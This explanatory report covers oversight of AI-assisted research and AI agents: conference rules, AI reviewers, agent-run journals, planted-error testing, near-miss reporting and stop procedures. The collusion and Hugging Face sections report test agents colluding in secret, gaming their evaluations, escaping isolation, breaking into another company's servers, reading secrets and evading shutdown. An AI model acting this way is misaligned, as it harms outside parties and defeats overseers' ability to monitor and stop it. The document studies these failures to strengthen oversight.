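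Replication means repeating a study to see whether the result holds. If other scientists repeat all 125 experiments with new data, about 64 of the true results and 2 of the false ones will pass, so about 3% of the results that pass will be wrong. But about 16 true results will fail, so one failed replication doesn't prove that the original was mistaken.

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 published psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications found one. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* lists similar failures in biomedicine and the social sciences, all in papers that had passed peer review.

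A failed replication helps other scientists only if they hear about it. Journals can publish a correction or retract the original paper, but later papers may already depend on the false result.

### Twice as many papers at STOC

AI has made papers much quicker to write, while careful review still takes hours of a specialist's time. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's public list of submissions for 2027 had 1,665 papers. Its programme committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers even if every paper needed only one reader.

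STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the pressure to AI tools that let people solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee worried that such authors couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers. Submissions to other conferences are growing too. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, they rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

Bad papers are easy to filter out, but competent papers that nobody needs would be much harder. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, by a former editor at the journal *Security Studies*, reports that submissions there doubled or tripled, and that the chief editor began rejecting 75% of them without review. The increase added little work because the AI-written papers were easy to recognise.

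STOC therefore introduced rules that make careless submissions more expensive:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Every author must be human, and STOC publishes the papers with their authors' names.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. If the video doesn't arrive on time, the paper counts as withdrawn.

The limit on papers per author forces someone who can generate fifty papers to choose the best five, but it doesn't limit the number of authors. ICLR allows 20 papers per author, or one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field, and it still received 60,000 papers.

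Making authors' names public puts their reputations at risk and makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. If the paper is public, reviewers can also give it to an AI tool without breaching confidentiality. But reviewers who know the names may favour famous authors, a bias that *Open science and modified funding lotteries* also describes.

The video is probably the best of the three, because a careful author can make one in an afternoon, while a careless one first has to learn what the paper means. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require a visible author to give the talk. Someone could still read an AI-written script, so a few live questions would be a harder test. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, which could punish a nervous speaker with a correct proof. They don't have to watch the videos, and watching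 all 1,665 at 25 minutes each would take about 690 hours.

STOC calls these rules experiments. Submissions still doubled, slightly exceeding the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. Nobody knows how many would have arrived without the rules.

### AI reviewers at scientific venues

AI could also do some of the reviewing. Before the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a version of Google's Gemini model built for mathematical rigour. *Fixing Science with AI* reproduces Google's results. Authors opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the time the experiment ended. Of the more than 120 participants who answered a survey, 97% found the feedback helpful. One said the tool had found a bug they had missed for months, which made their proof "entirely incorrect".

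The tool caught some serious errors, but a survey of authors can't show how many it missed, and the people who answered may have been the most satisfied. Google used a version of Gemini 2.5, which is much weaker than the models that now solve open problems, so today's tools probably catch more.

Other trials compare AI reviewers with human ones. Rising Researcher Academy's *AI peer reviewers are here* cites an AI reviewer whose scores for ICLR papers correlated at 0.42 with a human reviewer's, compared with 0.41 between two humans. *ReviewerToo* (2025) used a panel of AI reviewers and a final summary to sort 1,963 ICLR papers into accepted and rejected. It matched the conference's decision 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. This comparison favors the human reviewers because human scores helped determine the conference's decisions.

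Agreement with human reviewers is weak evidence that an AI reviewer is good, since human reviewers agree little with each other and missed most of the errors the BMJ planted. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer on papers written by AI and concludes that it can't be trusted on its own. Reviewers who could also inspect the files behind the papers found three kinds of failure. An operator choosing an AI reviewer would learn more by having specialists judge each of its criticisms separately than by measuring its agreement with human reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with 45 scientists and papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and blocks the AI reviewers from searching the publisher's websites for the real reviews.

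### Törnberg's rules for a society of agents

When agents write the papers and also review them, the old rules may no longer work. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that human peer review relies on lasting identities, a sense of duty and reviewers who think somewhat independently. Agents can be copied or replaced, have no professional obligations and often make correlated errors. He proposes seven principles, which would lead to rules like these in a journal run by agents:

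| Rule | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Review credits | Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editing, and spend them to submit papers |
| Separated roles | Reviewers judge whether a claim is sound; a separate process decides how much attention it deserves |
| Varied reviewers | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families |
| Judgments before discussion | Each reviewer records a verdict before seeing anyone else's |
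| Appeals | An independent party can reassess or overturn a decision |
| Correction | Replications and challenges earn rewards too, and a correction carries over to later papers that used the result |

People would still set the research goals and decide which risks are acceptable, and they would revise the rules as they learned how the agents responded.

The credits address STOC's problem by making the supply of reviews grow with the number of papers. If every paper needs three reviews and each review earns one credit, submitting a paper could require three credits. Submitting 1,665 papers would then require 4,995 credits, one for each review the papers need. A newcomer would have to review first or borrow credits from the journal.

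Judging soundness separately from importance also makes sense for agents. A careful replication of a known result is worth recording even if few people need to read it, and an online journal has no page limit.

### MoltJournal and the agents' own journal

Törnberg has built a journal, MoltJournal, that applies five of the principles but not human direction or the revision of rules through experiments. Agents submit papers and reviews through a software interface. The rules are in a public, machine-readable document with a version number for each revision, and a public log records every decision. Each contribution lists the model that produced it, but a persistent operator is responsible for it.

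Törnberg discloses that he designed and runs MoltJournal. He reports no results from it, so it illustrates the rules but is not yet evidence that they work. He suggests testing the principles by giving similar groups of agents different rules and measuring outcomes such as how well they find known errors in manuscripts.

The closest thing to a trial so far took place on the preprint site alphaXiv from August to November 2026. According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. One laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers read the code and reran experiments, which few human reviewers have time to do, and found errors that nobody could have seen in the manuscript.

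Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people, without knowing which were which:

| Average score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Importance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

AI judges may prefer work that resembles their own, so the results in the first two rows need confirmation from people or replications. Agents tended to choose familiar topics, and people still had to pick out the papers worth attention. The trial had no comparison group working under different rules, so it can't show how much the reviewing contributed.

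### Collusion

A group of agents could agree to approve one another's papers. Suppose one operator secretly controls a share f of a journal's reviewers, and the journal picks three at random for each paper. The chance that the operator gets at least two of the three is

P(majority) = 3f² − 2f³

This is 2.8% when f is 10%, and 15.6% when f is 25%. These figures depend on reviewers being selected at random. Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want, so colluding reviewers can ask for each other's. *CABAL* (2026) simulates this bidding with AI agents.

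Törnberg's requirement that reviewers come from different operators would prevent one operator from supplying two of the three reviewers, if the journal knows who operates each agent. It does less to stop two operators from trading favourable reviews, and recording verdicts before discussion doesn't help if the reviewers agreed on them beforehand. The journal could look for pairs of operators who always approve each other's papers and have a third party review those papers again.

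Agents may also collude without being told to. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation on OpenAI's internal security tests. They found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the evaluation worked. A rule that reviewers must judge separately therefore depends on how well the system prevents them from communicating.

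### Shallow reviews written for credit

An agent can write a polite, empty review in seconds. Let a careful review cost h to produce and a shallow one l, and let a credit be worth v. If the journal recognises a shallow review with probability q, refuses the credit and imposes a penalty F, an operator who cares only about money will submit shallow reviews when

h − l > q(v + F)

Suppose a careful review costs $10 of computing, a shallow one costs $0.10 and a credit is worth $11. If the journal only withheld the credit from shallow reviews it recognised, it would have to recognise 90% of them for careful reviews to pay as well as shallow ones. If it also took away eight credits, worth $88, recognising 10% would be enough. The journal could reach 10% by checking one review in five, provided its checkers recognise half of the shallow reviews they read.

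Törnberg suggests subjecting reviews to review, but it is hard to define an adequate review. If agents earn credits for finding faults, they will invent them, and if they earn credits for agreeing with other reviewers, they will guess the popular answer. An agent-run political science journal, in its *Review process*, asks each reviewer to find the paper's weakest claim and propose evidence that would disprove it. Such a review is harder to fake than general praise, and an editor can check whether the proposed evidence would disprove the claim.

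The same journal lowers a reviewer's reputation for repeatedly missing the three-day deadline. But if no reviews arrive in time, the editor can review the paper, so one agent fills both roles. It would be safer to leave the paper unpublished.

Journals for people are trying other incentives. *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) announces a journal that pays reviewers, attributes their reviews to them and publishes summaries of the reviews. Paying an agent's operator would create the same temptation as credits, so payment would also have to depend on a check of the review.

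### Copied and renamed agents

All of these penalties fail if an operator can abandon an agent with a ruined reputation and register the same model, with the same faults, under a new name. Human scientists can't start over as easily, because they spend years building a reputation and have only one career.

Collusion is also easier when one operator can easily register many agents. MoltSci, a publishing site for agents, limits registration to one request per IP address per day. In a pool of 270 honest reviewers, an operator with one address could add 30 agents in a month and control 10% of the pool. After three months, it would control 25%. An operator with 30 addresses could reach 10% in a day.

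A good reputation can also mislead. If an operator replaces the model behind an agent that has written 200 careful reviews, the new model's reviews appear under a record that the old model built. MoltJournal holds the operator responsible and records the model behind each contribution. This seems right, because the operator has something to lose and readers can see which model did the work. The journal still has to verify who the operator is, for instance through a company registration or a deposit. ICLR's limit for new authors suggests also giving newcomers few privileges until they have a record. This slows down honest newcomers, but it makes a new identity much less valuable.

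The invoice company already knows who operates its agents and would gain nothing by paying them in credits, but it could adopt appeals. The clerk now stops about 47 correct payments a month. A supplier whose bill is refused could ask someone who took no part in the decision to review it. Appeals would correct some false alarms and show how common they are. They would not reveal many overpayments, because suppliers have little reason to appeal against those.

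## Testing the checks and acting on warnings

The invoice company learns about some of its false alarms through appeals, because suppliers complain when they don't get paid. Missed errors are harder to count. If the clerk stops 48 wrong payments in a month, the company can't tell from that number alone whether another 12 got through or another 120. It can find out by planting errors of its own, as the BMJ did with manuscripts.

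### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have a more extreme version of this problem, because almost no passengers carry bombs. Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report the weapon see a message that it was fictional, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it. This lets the airport measure each screener's catch rate without anyone having to smuggle a weapon.

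The fictional weapons probably also keep screeners alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors can therefore improve a check as well as measure it, and the check may catch fewer errors if the planting stops.

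These pictures test only the person at the X-ray screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. A screener who spots every fictional gun still can't stop one hidden under a passenger's jacket, so an operator needs to test the whole process as well as each check.

For the invoice company, the auditor could add 20 seeded errors a month to the clerk's riskiest 1,000 payments:

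1. The auditor copies real bills and alters them, for instance by doubling an amount or removing a credit note. Some copies repeat mistakes that the agent has made before.
2. The auditor lists the altered bills where neither the clerk nor the agent can read the list. The payment program refuses to pay anything on it, so a miss costs nothing.
3. The bills go through the ordinary queue at irregular times.
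4. At the end of the month, the auditor shows the clerk the ones that got through and removes them all from the books.

If the clerk catches 16 of the 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%. The clerk stopped 48 real errors, so the estimated total is about 60 (48 ÷ 0.8), of which about 12 got through. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, and the total number of real errors from 51 to 85. If the clerk caught 80 of 100 planted errors over five months, the range for the catch rate would narrow to 71–87%.

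The planted errors may also be too easy, since people tend to invent the kinds of mistake they already know about. If the clerk catches 80% of the planted errors but only 39% of the real ones, then 48 catches mean there were about 123 real errors, not the 60 estimated from the 80% rate. Reusing the agent's own past mistakes as planted errors helps with this problem.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

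Another method needs no fake errors. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch is marked. The company can do the same by having two reviewers check the same payments separately. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists.

The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, then those 24 are 60% of the total, which must be 40. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors and share m of them, the estimated total is

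N = n₁n₂ / m = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about 4 remain unfound. With numbers this small, anything from none to about nine is plausible.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose 20 more payments went to false bank accounts, and neither reviewer checks bank accounts. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 40, but there are now 60 errors and the reviewers have missed 24 of them.

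Correlated errors make the estimate too low in a particularly unhelpful way. Take two AI checkers that each miss 10% of 1,000 faults:

| Correlation between their misses | Faults both miss | Estimated faults both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 6 |
| 0.44 | 50 | 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

As the correlation rises, the checkers miss more of the same faults, but their lists also overlap more, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many faults remain. Two copies of the same model could produce identical lists, making the estimate zero.

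The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on amounts and the other on bank accounts, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they have found nearly all of them. When the reviewers have similar training or use the same model, the company should treat the estimate as a minimum and plant some errors of the kinds both might miss.

### Five measures

| Measure | For the invoice company | How it can mislead |
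|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of planted errors that the clerk stops | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| False alarms | Share of correct payments that the clerk stops | 5% sounds low, but it makes up 47 of the clerk's 95 refusals |
| Time to detection | Days from a wrong payment to its discovery | It leaves out errors that nobody has discovered |
| Time to reversal | Days from discovery until the money is back | It leaves out money that never comes back |
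| Share of approvals refused | 95 of 1,000, or 9.5% | It falls if the agent improves or if the clerk stops reading |

Better oversight can increase the average time to detection. Suppose the company finds ten errors in a month, on average five days after they happened. The next month, its first audit finds ten more errors, all six months old. The average rises from five days to about three months, even though the company has now found twice as many errors. It should therefore report the number of errors found alongside the average.

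The refusal rate is the easiest of these to collect and probably the hardest to interpret. If the company halved the agent's error rate, the clerk would refuse about 7.3% of payments instead of 9.5%. The same drop would occur if the agent stayed as it was and the clerk's catch rate fell from 80% to about 43%. The company can distinguish the two cases by planting errors, because the clerk's catch rate on them would fall only in the second case.

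A check can be useful even if it rarely refuses anything. The company phones suppliers about 600 large or unusual payments a year and might stop one fraud. That would be a refusal rate of under 0.2%, but the check would save $500,000.

None of these numbers should determine the clerk's pay. A bonus for refusals, for example, would produce more false alarms.

### Practising the stop

Planted errors test whether anyone notices a failure, while drills test the response, particularly whether staff can stop the agent and undo its work.

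The invoice agent makes about 60 payments an hour during office hours, so taking three hours to stop it would allow another 180. To run a drill, the auditor could ask whoever is on duty to stop the agent without warning them beforehand, perhaps late on a Friday when the finance manager is away. The auditor would then time how long it takes until the last payment goes out. Closing the agent's window may not be enough, because scheduled payments could still go out and other copies of the agent could still be running.

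The company should practise undoing the agent's work in a test copy of its systems. The auditor changes a supplier's bank account number, lets the agent make some payments, and then asks staff to correct the record and find every payment that used the wrong number. The drill should also interrupt the agent halfway through a payment. If the agent has sent the money but not yet recorded the payment, it may pay the same bill again when it restarts.

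Staff are more likely to stop the agent if the company can manage without it. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, expects firms to stress-test their AI systems and maintain fallback options. For the invoice company, this could mean having staff pay one day's urgent bills by hand twice a year.

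### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Drills and planted errors cover only the failures someone thought of. Near misses can reveal others, but usually only the people involved know about them, and they may prefer to keep quiet.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

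The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to use it, because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA pays for and NASA still runs, protects people who report in several ways:

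- NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.
- The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.
- If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the pilot reported it within ten days, didn't commit it deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

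The waiver gives a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace a selfish reason to report it. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how often something happens. A rise could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots trust the system.

The invoice company could similarly promise not to punish staff for honest mistakes that they report within a week. Suppose the clerk approves a $40,000 payment, realises that it is a duplicate and cancels it before the bank's cut-off. If reporting this would cost the clerk a bonus, the company may never learn that the gate let a duplicate through. The software should also record every payment cancelled during a hold, so that the company doesn't depend entirely on staff reports. Even a near miss as visible as Citigroup's $81 trillion credit became public only when a newspaper reported it about ten months later.

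### Reporting schemes for AI

Most legal duties to report AI incidents start only after serious harm. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the definition of that term mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act similarly defines a serious incident by the harm it led to. The public AI Incident Database is broader but relies heavily on news coverage, so it is unlikely to include near misses that companies don't disclose.

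Firms must already tell the FCA about major incidents, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to extend this duty to significant AI failures and near misses. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called near-miss reporting for AI agents a regulatory priority and said it was becoming a national security priority too.

This should produce more useful warnings than waiting for harm. But the FCA can also fine the firms that report to it, so a firm might decide that an embarrassing near miss wasn't "significant". Pilots were wary of the FAA for much the same reason. Sending reports to a separate body, or promising leniency to firms that report promptly, would probably bring in more.

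### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking tests of how well they could exploit security flaws, and they were looking for the answers. OpenAI, which ran the tests, had meant to isolate them from the internet. The following timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | Warning | Response |
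|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continue to use the board in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | A shared software service fails, and investigators find that it has been under unauthorised control | OpenAI rebuilds the service, fixes the weaknesses it knows about and resumes testing on 7 July |
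| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken into its systems | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data are affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after testing resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

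The OpenAI staff who investigated on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise that it existed or mattered when they dealt with the failure in early July. They repaired the service the agents had misused and restarted the tests without asking why separate agents were cooperating. The on-call staff's decision to let the test continue may have been understandable, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking. Operators of such tests should therefore decide beforehand which actions are out of scope, such as contacting other agents or reaching the internet, and stop the test when one occurs.

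Detection also involved some luck. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI describes that attack as separate from the events that led to the break-in. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, which had already found traces of it.

Because the tests were still running two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The company reported that it had shut down the family of research models involved by 23 July, then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. A drill might have revealed both the delay in stopping the tests and the incomplete shutdown.

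### What was missing and what changed

To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the tests without several safeguards that it uses in its products:

- filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work
- standing instructions that tell an agent to stay within its task
- a second model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them

The company also concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work instead of research tests.

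OpenAI reports that its product safeguards can cut the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level, and that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made these findings itself, after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June staff received an alert but let the test continue.

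The most important change is therefore probably that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can conclusively show, within 30 minutes of being notified, that the alert is false. Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, at any hour for the most severe alerts. On 19 July these deadlines would have stopped the agents more than an hour and a half before they read the secrets. The rule will also interrupt some harmless research, but those interruptions are usually temporary, and they help prevent the theft of outsiders' code, which can't be undone.

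OpenAI is also isolating its test environments more strongly and building tools that can stop every test of a given type at once. It is working on a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert. A new protocol will specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Several of these measures were still plans in August.

Another warning came from the tests themselves, where no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The invoice agent could face similar pressure if the company tells it to clear a backlog containing bills that match no order. It needs an acceptable way to hand back a task it can't do, and the company should count how often it does.

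Outsiders can check only part of this account. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, the response to the compromised service on 5 and 6 July, and the slow stop on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A shared reporting system might have let each company learn from the others sooner.

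### Who can suspend an agent

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision when risks emerged. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees an AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it. The FCA's publication creates no new rules, but the FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems.

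The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October that are more specific on some points. Under them, financial institutions should keep an inventory of their AI systems that names the people accountable for them, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). An inventory that also covered every running copy would have helped OpenAI find the version it missed until 29 July.

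The guidelines also make institutions accountable for AI that they buy from others. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that an institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside service if it can't reduce the service's risks to an acceptable level. The expectations take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, and MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. In July, MAS had also published a framework for authorising agents' actions, assessing them before they take effect and recording them, but Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it isn't regulatory guidance.

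Naming an accountable manager doesn't ensure that anyone can stop the agent on a Saturday night. The person who notices a problem is often junior, and a manager who promised savings from the agent may hesitate to switch it off. The invoice company should therefore treat stopping and restarting differently:

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Suspend the agent, or limit it to small payments | Anyone on duty in the payments team, without asking first |
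| Investigate and report the cause | The finance manager, who is accountable for the agent, or a named deputy |
| Restart the agent | The finance manager and the company's owner together, after reading the report |

A mistaken suspension usually delays work by a few hours, and the company shouldn't punish a clerk for one. A mistaken restart can do far more harm, as OpenAI found after 7 July. Before approving a restart, the owner should check whether the report explains why the agent misbehaved or only how the company repaired the damage.
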